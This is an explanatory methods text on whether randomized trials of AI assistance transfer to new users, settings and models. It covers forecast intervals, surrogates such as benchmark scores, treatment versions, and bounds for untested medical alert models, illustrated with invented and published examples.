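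Even the narrow range for Bosnia is fragile. Allowing for sampling error widens it to between about −1,070 and 1,407. When the researchers split the data differently for estimation, the assumptions contradicted the estimates in four of seven attempts. A weaker version of the last assumption, which compares each combination only with the features that make it up, does not settle whether the effect is positive or negative. The successful prediction for Bosnia therefore depended mainly on a strong assumption rather than on the six other trials.

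### Forecast intervals for transfer

With enough studies, researchers can estimate how large a transfer method's errors usually are without assuming that effects follow a bell curve. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) repeatedly make predictions from some data sets and test them on another. They collect the errors from every possible choice of data sets and use the range that contains most of them as a forecast interval for the error in a new setting.

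If there are n data sets, each prediction uses r of them, and the interval runs from the (1 − τ) quantile of the errors to the τ quantile, then the chance that it contains the new error is at least

(2τ − 1) × (n − r)/(n + 1)

In the invented example, applying one study's result directly to another of the five settings gives an error of at most 0.70 in either direction. Even if the interval covers this whole range, the formula guarantees coverage of only 4/6, or 67%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would take at least 39 studies when each prediction uses one study. Few questions about AI's effects on people have been tested in that many comparable trials.

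Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had said what various lotteries were worth to them. They compared economic theories of risk with flexible machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which predicts outcomes much as a causal forest predicts effects. When trained and tested on the same group, the machine-learning methods were more accurate in 38 of the 44 groups. But when the researchers applied the predictions to another group, the upper ends of the machine-learning methods' forecast intervals were about twice as high as those of the economic theories.

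This was mostly because different groups had seen different lotteries. In data from 30 countries where people had judged nearly the same lotteries, the two kinds of method transferred about equally well. A flexible method can learn what people do in familiar cases, but it needs some correct theory to extend this to unfamiliar ones. This is a reason to be cautious about using a causal forest to predict effects on kinds of users or tasks missing from the trial.

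The guarantee assumes that the new setting comes from the same pool as the old ones, so it does not cover trends over time. Andrews and colleagues offer a version for settings that differ systematically, but it requires someone to state how large the difference could be. Trends are a particular concern where technology changes quickly. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) argues that the internet increasingly creates this problem for research on politics and society, because findings from different years no longer describe the same world.

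### Transferring only the sign

Some decisions depend only on the direction of an effect, which is easier to transfer than its size. In the example of the six analysts, novices gained 18 points and experienced analysts lost 2, so the average gain is positive in any office where more than 10% of the analysts are novices. The manager doesn't need to know the exact share. If both groups had gained, the average would be positive for any mix of the two.

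Researchers can also ask in how many settings the effect is clearly positive. For each of the five invented studies, they calculate a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this high if the true effect were zero. The p-values are below 0.00001 for the two largest effects, then 0.001, 0.07 and 0.69. To test whether the effect is positive in at least three settings, they multiply the third-smallest p-value by three, because if at most two effects were positive, there would be at least three chances for a misleadingly small p-value. The result is 0.004, which is strong evidence for at least three positive effects. To test for at least four, they double the fourth-smallest p-value and get about 0.13, which is weak evidence.

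If an effect has the same sign across studies, that supports a forecast of its sign in a new setting only if the studies varied the things likely to differ there. Five positive results from volunteers at technology firms are weak evidence that the effect would be positive in a hospital. Knowing the sign is also not enough when the decision depends on a threshold, for example when the gain must be worth more than the software costs.

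### How strong would an unmeasured modifier have to be?

After adjusting for everything they measured, researchers can calculate how much an unmeasured modifier would have to matter to overturn their conclusion. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) covers trials whose participants volunteered from a larger population. One example is a Chinese firm that tested working from home on employees who had asked for it and found large productivity gains. The firm wants to know what would happen if everyone worked from home.

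Their method starts from the change that results from adjusting for measured characteristics and multiplies it by a number Φ:

effect in the whole population ≈ trial effect + Φ × (adjusted effect − trial effect)

Suppose volunteers for a trial of a writing assistant gained 8 points, and adjusting for experience gives an estimate of 4 points for all staff. If Φ is 1, unmeasured characteristics cause no further bias and 4 is correct. For the true effect to be zero, Φ would have to be 2. Since 1/Φ is the share of the association between volunteering and benefiting from the assistant that measured characteristics explain, a true effect of zero is only as plausible as experience explaining just half of that association.

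If employees volunteer because they correctly expect to benefit, Φ is at least 1, so the adjustment is in the right direction but probably too small. In the extreme case where people know their own gains exactly and volunteer on that basis, 1/Φ equals the share of the variation in gains that the measured characteristics explain. If experience explained 40% of that variation, Φ would be 2.5 and the average effect on all staff would be −2.

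The approximation works best when volunteering is close to random. It can give false reassurance when the adjustment hardly changes the result. The change may be small because the researchers measured the wrong characteristics, and multiplying it by 2 or 3 still gives a small change.

Another approach measures how different a population would have to be from the trial's participants for the average effect to disappear. Devaux and Egami developed such a measure, and Egami's free software package *exr* computes it. The software estimates how the effect varies within the trial, by default with a forest method, and finds the population most similar to the participants in which the average effect would be zero. It reports the difference as a number from 0 to 1, with higher values for more different populations. This requires no data from a target population, which helps when nobody knows yet who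 will use the treatment.

In the package's example, which uses LaLonde's data on job training, the robustness is 0.35. This is moderate compared with the suggested benchmarks of 0.14 for surveys of random samples and 0.57 for surveys of online workers. The effect would disappear in a population with an average age of 23.0 instead of 24.5, 84% instead of 78% lacking a degree, and small differences in other characteristics. But when the calculation allows for sampling error, the robustness falls to 0, because the effect in the trial itself was barely distinguishable from zero.

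Andrews and Oster state that their method does not extend to other places or periods, because it requires the trial's participants to be part of the target population. The robustness measure does not require this, but it depends on differences between the people in the trial. If the participants all used the same AI model, their results contain no information about how the effect changes between models.

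## Why is a new model harder to allow for than new users?

A company with few novices can still learn from a trial in which most participants were novices if the trial also included some experts, because researchers can give the experts' results more weight. They can't make this adjustment for a company that buys next year's model, because no participant used that model.

In the table of six analysts, a trial reveals some of the marks in each column. A new column for a chatbot released next year would be empty for all six, and recruiting 6,000 analysts for the same trial would not fill it. If the search engine hasn't changed, the marks with it are still useful, so the old trial can supply at most that half of the new comparison.

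### When are two models the same treatment?

People who apply an old result to a new model treat both as "AI access". Whether that is justified depends on consistency, the assumption that connects potential outcomes with data. If Y(a) is the outcome a person would have under treatment a, consistency means that anyone who actually receives a has the outcome Y(a). *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes a debate over whether this is an assumption or an axiom. Consistency can fail, even though it sounds obvious, because it requires Y(a) to be a single value. An analyst who would score 60 with one chatbot and 75 with another has no single "score with a chatbot".

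VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome under version k of treatment a, so each patient has a separate potential outcome for each surgeon. The versions don't matter if these outcomes are all the same, a condition called treatment-variation irrelevance:

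Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, analysts might write equally good reports with two chatbots but end up knowing less about their subject with one of them.

If the versions do matter, researchers can count each one as a separate treatment. This restores consistency, but a trial of this year's chatbot then no longer counts as a trial of next year's. Or they can keep the broad treatment and accept an average over its versions. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that a randomized trial can still estimate the effect of everyone receiving the treatment rather than the control, each in the version they would have got in the trial, even if nobody recorded who received which version. Such an estimate is useful, for example, to a patient who can choose whether to have surgery but not who performs it.

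Suppose people with AI access can choose between two chatbots. Three quarters choose A and gain 10 points, and the rest choose B and gain 2. The effect of AI access is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points. An employer whose staff are similar and would make the same choices can expect a gain of 8 points, but an employer that licenses only B might get 2. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the people who chose B may have been experts who would have gained little from A as well. Randomizing access to AI doesn't randomize which chatbot people use, so to compare A with B, researchers must also assign the chatbots at random, or measure whatever affects both the choice of chatbot and the result.

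In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Hernán and VanderWeele apply the same reasoning to treatments that people can carry out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". According to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), an estimated effect of such a treatment applies only where its versions occur in the same proportions as in the study. When an office moves everyone to a new model, the share of people using that version of the treatment goes from zero in the trial to 100% in the office.

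The control can also have different versions. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that "treatment is better than control" always refers to the versions in use at the time, and that a version of the control that few people received might be better than every version of the treatment. For instance, if most of a comparison group used an ordinary search engine and only a few tried a free chatbot, we can learn little about the chatbot from that group.

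### What if the model changes during the study?

Many trials mix versions because companies release new models while the study is running. The biology trial began in June 2025 with the models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology tasks, participants received Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users the study could hardly have detected one.

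*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model updates that reach all participants at once from those that don't. When participants have different versions, the differences between versions can distort the comparison between groups. The comparison may still be sound if everyone gets the update at the same time, but the study then measures the effect of a changing system over a particular period.

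Suppose a model adds 4 points to each weekly report for six weeks, and its replacement adds 12 points for two more weeks. The average gain over the eight weeks is (6 × 4 + 2 × 12)/8 = 6 points, which is wrong for both models. Researchers who know the date of the update can report the 4 and the 12 separately. But participants had already practiced for six weeks when they began using the replacement, so some of the increase may be due to practice. People who start with the replacement may therefore gain less than 12 points.

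Researchers don't always know about an update. One interviewee said that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests while the team was preparing its experiment. Even a dated version name may not guarantee that the model is unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that used a version of GPT-4o labelled August 2024. With the same procedure and version name, the main measure averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that the provider must have changed the model without announcing it. This is an inference from a single case, but it gives trial teams a reason to rerun a fixed set of prompts throughout a study.

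### Where does a new model enter the diagram?

In a selection diagram, S points to experience if the target has more or fewer novices than the trial. A new model instead changes how access to AI affects the mark, so S points to the mark itself. Adjusting for experience blocks the path S → experience → mark, but adjusting for experience, age, language or any other characteristic of the users leaves S → mark open.

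In the first version of the writing-assistant example, novices gained 12 points and experts 2, so the transport formula predicted an average gain of 4 for a company where 20% of staff are novices. Suppose the company buys a successor that raises novices' scores by 15 points and experts' by 9. The true average gain is now 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2. The formula still predicts 4 because it adjusts for the shares of novices and experts but uses their gains with the old assistant. More detailed staff records would not reduce this error.

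### Could measured attributes rescue the transfer?

A transfer may still be possible if researchers can identify which attributes of a model affect people. Suppose a model affects them only through its accuracy on the task, its speed, its style, how much it does without instructions and how often it refuses. Researchers can then draw the arrow from S to these attributes instead of to the mark, and measuring the attributes blocks the path from S to the mark. If every user gets a model with the same attributes, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for variables that the treatment affects reduces to a single term, which is how people performed in earlier trials with models that had the new model's attributes. This approach is appealing because a developer can measure many attributes of a new model without recruiting anyone.

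This attribute assumption is demanding because it requires two models with the same measured attributes to have the same effect on the same person. This is treatment-variation irrelevance applied to models that match on those attributes. The new model's attributes must also lie within the range that earlier trials covered, and a trial of a single model covers only one point.

Suppose researchers test three chatbots that differ only in accuracy. The chatbots answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly, and they raise the marks on users' reports by 2, 5 and 8 points. A straight line through these results predicts a gain of 6.5 points for a new model with 75% accuracy, which is reasonable. The same line predicts 12.5 points for a model with 95% accuracy, but none of the tested chatbots was nearly that accurate. The gain might level off because reports are already close to full marks, or it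 might shrink because people stop checking the chatbot's answers. Real models also differ in many ways at once. If the more accurate model was also faster in every trial, researchers can't tell which attribute helped, so they can't reliably predict the effect of an accurate but slow model.

*Zero-shot causal learning* (2023) presents a method for predicting the effect of a new treatment, such as a newly discovered drug, from its attributes before anyone has received it. In the paper's tests, the method did better than strong methods trained on data from the treatments being predicted. But such a method has to learn from other treatments with recorded attributes and outcomes, and very few AI models have been through comparable human trials.

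The attribute assumption can fail when researchers did not measure something that matters. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) reports that the same prompt made GPT-4o "friendly enough" but GPT-5.1 "too friendly". Tone might affect what patients are willing to reveal, but a test of medical accuracy would not measure it. The developers also found that prompts that worked with GPT-4o needed more work with GPT-5, so some of what users learn about one model may be useless with the next.

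An attribute can also depend on who is using the model and which safeguards are running. Accuracy may be much higher on questions from experts than on questions from novices, who leave out details or don't know what to ask. The models in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so a public version of the same model might refuse questions that participants could ask.

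A move from chat to agents is harder still to allow for, because it changes what the user does. An analyst with a chatbot asks questions, chooses among the answers and writes the report. An analyst with an agent, which carries out a whole task by itself, describes the assignment and reviews the finished report. Trials of chatbots contain no information about that degree of autonomy. The other attributes also stop meaning the same thing:

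- The speed of a reply matters less when nobody is waiting for it.
- Accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to whole reports. If a report takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of reports will contain no mistake (0.95²⁰).
- Novices may have gained most from the chatbot because it supplied knowledge they lacked, but they may need that same knowledge to review an agent's report.

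Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully anticipate in their guidelines how people's interactions with AI systems may change as the systems become more autonomous.

### Benchmark scores as surrogates

People often expect a new model to help users more because it scores higher on a benchmark. They are using the score as a surrogate, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is slow or expensive to measure. Cancer researchers similarly use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

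Under Prentice's standard condition (1989), a surrogate is valid if, once we know its value, knowing which treatment someone received does not help us predict their outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains two ways this condition can fail. The treatment may affect the outcome other than through the surrogate, or a hidden cause may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

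Even if a treatment works entirely through a surrogate, the surrogate can be invalid when a hidden cause affects both it and the outcome. Suppose the quality of an analyst's first draft is a surrogate for the quality of the final report, and talented analysts write better drafts and better reports. A chatbot improves everyone's draft. An analyst who produced a good draft with the chatbot is therefore likely to be less talented than one who produced an equally good draft alone, and will probably write a worse final report. Because knowing who had the chatbot helps predict the quality of the report even when the drafts are equally good, draft quality is not a valid surrogate.

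*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. The method uses older data to learn how the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one, then applies this prediction to each participant in a new experiment and compares the averages for the treated and untreated groups. For example, if each extra point on a draft went with an extra half point on the final report in the older data, and a chatbot raises draft scores by 8 points, the predicted effect on final reports is 4 points.

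The researchers tested the method on a job training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Besides random assignment, the method requires surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition, and comparability. Comparability means that the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one equally well in the old data and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as claims that a relationship stays the same. For surrogacy, it must be the same in the treated and untreated groups, and for comparability, in the two sets of data. Both are doubtful if the older data come from analysts who wrote their own drafts, because an analyst may understand a chatbot's draft less well and then do less to improve it.

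A further weakness of benchmark scores is that all users of a model share one score, whereas each analyst has their own draft. A trial with 5,000 users of one model therefore provides only one example of how a score relates to a gain, and researchers need trials of many models to learn the relationship. That relationship can also change once people rely on it. Pearl and Bareinboim note that declaring something a surrogate encourages efforts to control it directly, as when drug companies rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, the model's score may rise without the model becoming more helpful to users.

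### When the score rises and the outcome falls

A treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate that is itself good for that outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that even a strong correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a surrogate good.

In an invented example, users answer 100 questions with a model's help. The old model gets 70 right and the new one gets 90. Users know the old model makes many mistakes, so they check its answers and correct 90% of the wrong ones. They trust the new model more and correct only 20% of its wrong answers. They never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows how many final answers are right.

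| Model | Users correct 90% of mistakes | Users correct 20% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 70 right | 97 | 76 |
| New model, 90 right | 99 | 92 |

The new model gives better results in both columns, so a higher-scoring model helps users whose habits stay fixed. But changing the model also changes users' habits. Their right answers fall from 97 with the old model to 92 with the new one, even though the model's own score rises by 20.

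*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Two of them hold in this example: users are at least as likely to give a right final answer when the model is right as when it is wrong, and the new model is right at least as often as the old one. The third requires users of the new model to do at least as well as users of the old one whenever the two models do equally well on a question. It fails because, when the model is wrong, the final answer is right 90% of the time with the old model and only 20% of the time with the new one. Finding this out takes a study of people, because a benchmark can measure how often the new model is wrong but not how often users correct it.

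Some people can be harmed even when the average improves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can make some people's outcomes worse even if it worsens nobody's surrogate (the measure used in place of the outcome) and improving the surrogate harms nobody.

The biology trial shows that a model can score well on benchmarks without raising people's success rate. The trial used models that had done well on biology benchmarks, but only 4 of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without.

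A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so this result is not an example of the surrogate paradox. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They suggest that the benchmarks overstated the models' value to novices, who may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants may also have lacked the skill to use the models well. Those who used LLMs more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

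## Can an old trial bound the effect of a model it never tested?

Researchers can learn more about a new model by running it on the individual cases from an old trial than from a benchmark score, which summarizes its performance in one number. If the new model gives the same output for a patient as the old model did, the trial may already show what happens to such patients. If the output differs, the outcome is unknown but lies between the worst and best possible. Averaging over both kinds of case gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest average outcomes that the data and assumptions allow.

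Researchers have developed this idea for classifiers, models that put each case into one of a few categories, such as high or low risk.

### Reusing the cases where two models agree

The simplest version assumes that two models that give the same output for a patient lead to the same outcome. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, build a trial design called BRIDGE on this assumption. It is for models that flag high-risk patients for some extra care. Researchers reuse the old trial's records for patients whom both models flag, and concentrate recruitment on patients whom only the new model flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags, then

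effect of the care = c × (effect where both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect where only the new model flags)

The main example is Mirai, a model that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms. In a simulated trial, women in the top 5% of risk are randomly assigned to an extra MRI scan or standard screening. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. On 130,712 real mammograms, an older model flagged 46.6% of the cases that Mirai flagged. If researchers had already completed a trial of the older model, they could reuse 9,503 of its records and recruit only 10,889 more women, saving about $2.85 million in scans. The saving depends on how similar the models are. Another early model, trained to judge breast density instead of cancer risk, flagged only 2.5% of Mirai's cases, so its trial would contribute few reusable records.

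Besides agreement between the models, the checklist from Nercessian and colleagues requires the two trials to have similar patients, outcome measures, treatments and compliance by doctors. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, the old records will overstate how many cancers there are to catch.

In the Mirai example, doctors' opinions of the model hardly matter, because the model only selects the women and the trial's protocol determines who gets a scan. But many systems send alerts that doctors are free to ignore, and doctors may respond differently to the same alert from two different models.

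### Allowing for trust

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow for this difference. In their causal graph, a patient's outcome depends on the patient's characteristics, the model's output for that patient, and the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy or rate of false alarms. Performance is a proxy for users' trust, because doctors are more likely to act on an alert from a system that is seldom wrong.

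Ignoring doctors' trust in a system would make a useless trial look ideal. Researchers could test one system that never alerts and another that alerts for every patient, and they would have seen both outputs for every kind of patient. But doctors would soon ignore a system that always alerts, so researchers would learn little about how they respond to alerts from a good one.

Let Y(a, m) be a patient's outcome when a model with performance m gives output a, with higher values being better. Chen and Oberst make three assumptions about it:

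- Better performance does no harm for a given output: Y(a, m) ≤ Y(a, m′) whenever m is lower than m′.
- There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which doctors behave as they would without any model. The outcome is then the same at every level of performance.
- Outcomes have known limits. A survival rate, for instance, must lie between 0 and 1.

The first assumption compares models only where they give the same output, so a more accurate model could still lead to worse outcomes. The neutral output lets researchers use the comparison group, which had no model, as evidence about patients for whom the new model raises no alert.

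For each kind of patient, researchers then look up which models in the trial gave the output that the new model would give.

| Evidence in the old trial | Lowest possible mean outcome | Highest possible mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The output is neutral, and the trial included it | The observed mean | The observed mean |
| A model with equal performance gave this output | The observed mean | The observed mean |
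| Only worse-performing models gave it | The mean with the best of them | The best possible outcome |
| Only better-performing models gave it | The worst possible outcome | The mean with the worst of them |
| Both worse and better models gave it | The mean with the closest worse model | The mean with the closest better model |
| No model gave it | The worst possible outcome | The best possible outcome |

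Averaging each column over all patients gives the two bounds. They coincide only if the trial determines the outcome for every kind of patient. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow the bounds without further assumptions. They construct two possible worlds that produce identical trial data, as Bareinboim and Pearl do in their impossibility proof. The true outcome is at the lower bound in one world and at the upper bound in the other.

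### A more accurate model that saves fewer lives

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated system that warns doctors that a patient is about to develop a disease. There are four equally common types of patient, numbered 0 to 3. The trial has a comparison group without alerts, a group whose model alerts on type 1, and a group whose model alerts on types 2 and 3. The developers then propose two new models. Model A alerts on types 1, 2 and 3, and model B alerts on types 0 and 1.

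A model is right about a patient if it alerts and the disease develops, or if it doesn't alert and the disease doesn't develop. The disease develops in 90% of type 0 patients, 70% of type 1, 60% of type 2 and 50% of type 3. Model A is therefore right about 10%, 70%, 60% and 50% of these types respectively, so its accuracy is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4 = 0.475. The same calculation gives 0.625 for model B, and 0.425 and 0.375 for the two trialled models, so someone choosing by accuracy would pick B.

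In the simulation, an alert raises survival for types 1 to 3 by 0.5 plus a tenth of the model's accuracy. The accuracy term is included because doctors take a better model more seriously. For type 1, survival is 0.4 without an alert and 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.425 = 0.9425 with an alert from the trialled model. The next table repeats this calculation for the other types and applies the rules above. All its bounds are calculated from Chen and Oberst's survival formulas, so they contain no sampling error.

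| Patient type | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert in the trial | Bounds for model A | Bounds for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Never observed | 0.30 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.9425 | 0.9425 to 1 | 0.9425 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | | 0.704 to 0.825 | 0.361 to 0.625 |

Model A doesn't alert on type 0, so those patients survive at the same rate as without alerts. It alerts on the other three types, as did a less accurate model in the trial, so the survival rate for those patients is at least as high as in the trial and at most 1. Model B alerts on type 0, which no model in the trial did, so the survival rate for those patients, a quarter of the total, could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

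Average survival with the two trialled models was 0.436 and 0.569. The lower bound for A is above both of these and above the upper bound for B, so a hospital should choose A although B is more accurate. Model B is certainly better than no alerts, which gives a survival rate of 0.30, but the bounds don't show whether it is better than either trialled model. The formulas also give the true survival rates, 0.711 with A and 0.481 with B. B gets its high accuracy from alerting on type 0 patients, who are the most likely to fall ill. But an alert helps them much less than it helps other patients, perhaps because doctors are already watching such obvious cases.

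If we ignored trust, as BRIDGE does, we would predict a survival rate of exactly 0.704 for A. That is close to the true rate because trust has little effect in this simulation. For B, we would still know nothing about type 0.

Chen and Oberst call their bounds pessimistic because the bounds allow a new alert to do any amount of harm. If we assume that an alert never makes a patient worse off than no alert, survival for type 0 is at least 0.30, and the lower bound for B rises from 0.361 to 0.436. The new lower bound equals the survival rate with the model that alerts only on type 1, because B also alerts on those patients and we have assumed that its additional alerts do no harm.

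### Can trial data refute the assumptions?

A trial of at least two models can sometimes show that an assumption is false. To test whether better performance does no harm, researchers compare average outcomes under each model among patients for whom both models gave the same output. If outcomes were worse with the better model, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is wrong. To test whether the absence of an alert is neutral, they compare outcomes among patients for whom neither model raised an alert. A real difference between the two groups, in either direction, shows that it is not neutral. In this second test, the comparison group can take the place of one model's group.

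Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because the assumptions concern each patient and every possible model, while the tests compare averages for the models in the trial. A trial may also lack the data for a test. In the simulated trial, the two models agreed only about type 0, for whom neither raised an alert. Researchers could test whether no alert was neutral, but the lower bound for A also assumes that an alert from a better model does at least as much good. They couldn't test that because the models never alerted on the same type.

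The assumption that "no alert" is a neutral output is also doubtful in practice. A doctor who knows that a system rarely misses a case may relax when it raises no alert, and so act differently than without the system. Researchers can drop the assumption and treat "no alert" like any other output. In the simulation, the lower bounds would stay the same, but both upper bounds would rise to 1 because neither trialled model was as accurate as A or B. The trial would then no longer show that A is better than B. This approach still assumes that a better model's failure to alert does no extra harm, which is doubtful if doctors relax too much.

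### When trust makes mistakes costlier

The assumption that better performance does no harm is most plausible when a false alarm has minor consequences, and less plausible when people act on wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with errors. If people trust a better model more, they could follow its wrong advice more often, as in the earlier example of users who checked a better model less.

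*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. Its experiments varied how people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. This changed how often people followed the advice but hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. People who followed more of the advice gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong. The evidence is indirect because the experiments didn't vary the AI's accuracy.

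In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) include this effect in the bounds. They assume that more trust improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. They also let trust vary between subgroups, because a doctor may learn that a model is reliable for young patients but not for old ones. The bounds narrow mainly because of a new assumption, counterfactual correctness, meaning that a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as a wrong one would for the same person. Neither of the two changes to how trust is modelled narrows the bounds by itself.

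This provides information even about outputs that no trialled model gave. In the simulation above, 30% of type 0 patients survive without an alert. Suppose that this survival rate is 25% among those who develop the disease and 75% among those who don't (the split is invented). An alert is correct for the 90% who develop the disease, so at least 25% of them would survive with one. An alert is wrong for the other 10%, so at most 75% of them would survive with one. The lower bound for type 0 rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.225, and the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

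In other cases, the more realistic view of trust can widen the bounds. Model B's alerts on type 1 are wrong 30% of the time. If doctors trust B more than they trusted the model in the trial, B's wrong alerts may do more harm than the trial model's wrong alerts did, and the trial gives no upper bound on the extra harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new method on records of 1,891 defendants from an experiment on bail decisions. They simulated how judges would respond to alerts about people who might fail to appear in court, and scored the results from 0 to 1, with a penalty for requiring bail. The model in the simulated trial alerted on 28% of defendants. For a more sensitive version that alerted on 80%, Chen and Oberst's method put the average score between 0.153 and 0.857. The new method narrowed this range to between 0.430 and 0.761, and the true value was 0.726. For a different model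 that alerted on 46%, the width of the range fell from 0.362 to 0.121.

The researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond more strongly to alerts from more precise models, roughly as the method assumes. The results therefore show that the method can be informative when people behave this way, but not that real judges do. Even under these conditions, the first range covers a third of the scale, and for 37% of defendants its lower bound relied on assuming the worst possible outcome.

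The method also adds a requirement that researchers know the correct prediction for each person in the trial and that the model's prediction not change it. This requirement is reasonable for a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later. It is harder to meet with bail, because when a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared without it. When Zhang and colleagues hid those answers in another of their simulations, the bounds widened from 0.140 to 0.204 but still contained the true value.

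Trial data can refute counterfactual correctness too. Researchers look at cases where one trialled model was right and another was wrong, and check whether outcomes were better with the wrong one. That could happen if, for example, doctors tend to do the opposite of what a model suggests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which fits the assumption better. If an assumption fails, researchers can remove the rule based on it and use the worst or best possible outcome instead, which gives wider but still valid bounds.

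These bounds describe what would have happened if the new model had been in the old trial. They don't allow for users who have since become more skilled, or for a better comparator. They also use measured performance as a proxy for trust, which may depend as much on a model's reputation or the last mistake someone remembers.

### What is "the same output" in a conversation?

Two models that only decide whether to alert will often agree, because there are just two possible outputs, but two chatbots will almost never give the same long answer word for word. If only identical answers count as the same output and none match, the bounds run from the worst possible outcome to the best, and the old trial contributes only its comparison group.

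To get narrower bounds, researchers would have to treat some answers as equivalent even though they differ. Political scientists face the same problem when they study how texts affect readers. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) describe a "codebook function", a rule that reduces each text to a category or a few numbers. Every candidate's biography is unique, for example, but researchers can sort biographies by whether the candidate is a lawyer and compare how voters respond. Egami and colleagues stress that the right codebook depends on the question.

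For chatbots, an obvious codebook is quality, with graders marking each answer as good or poor. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, work out what such a grouping assumes in a related problem, predicting a new recommendation system's performance from an old one's records. The old system must have used every category the new system uses, in similar situations, which is a form of overlap. Within a category, it must make no difference which item a person receives.

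The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose that in an invented trial, half of an old chatbot's answers are good, and users average 80 marks after a good answer and 60 after a poor one, for an overall mean of 70. If 90% of a new chatbot's answers are good, we would predict a mean of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78. But suppose some good answers are excellent and lead to 86 marks, while the rest are adequate and lead to 78. The old chatbot's good answers average 80 because a quarter of them are excellent. If three quarters of the new chatbot's good answers are excellent, they average 84, and the true mean is 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 60 = 81.6.

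The prediction here is too low, but it could just as easily be too high, for example if the new chatbot's good answers are so long that people skim them. Saito and Joachims show that this kind of error disappears when the new system chooses items exactly as the old one did, and tends to grow as the two become less alike. Grouping by quality is therefore least reliable when the new model differs greatly from its predecessor, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. Separating excellent answers from adequate ones would correct the error in this example, but each finer category would contain fewer answers, and the new chatbot would be more likely to produce answers in categories where the old one had none.

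Tone can change too, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that readers respond to a text's other attributes as well as the labelled one, and that changing the label may change those other attributes.

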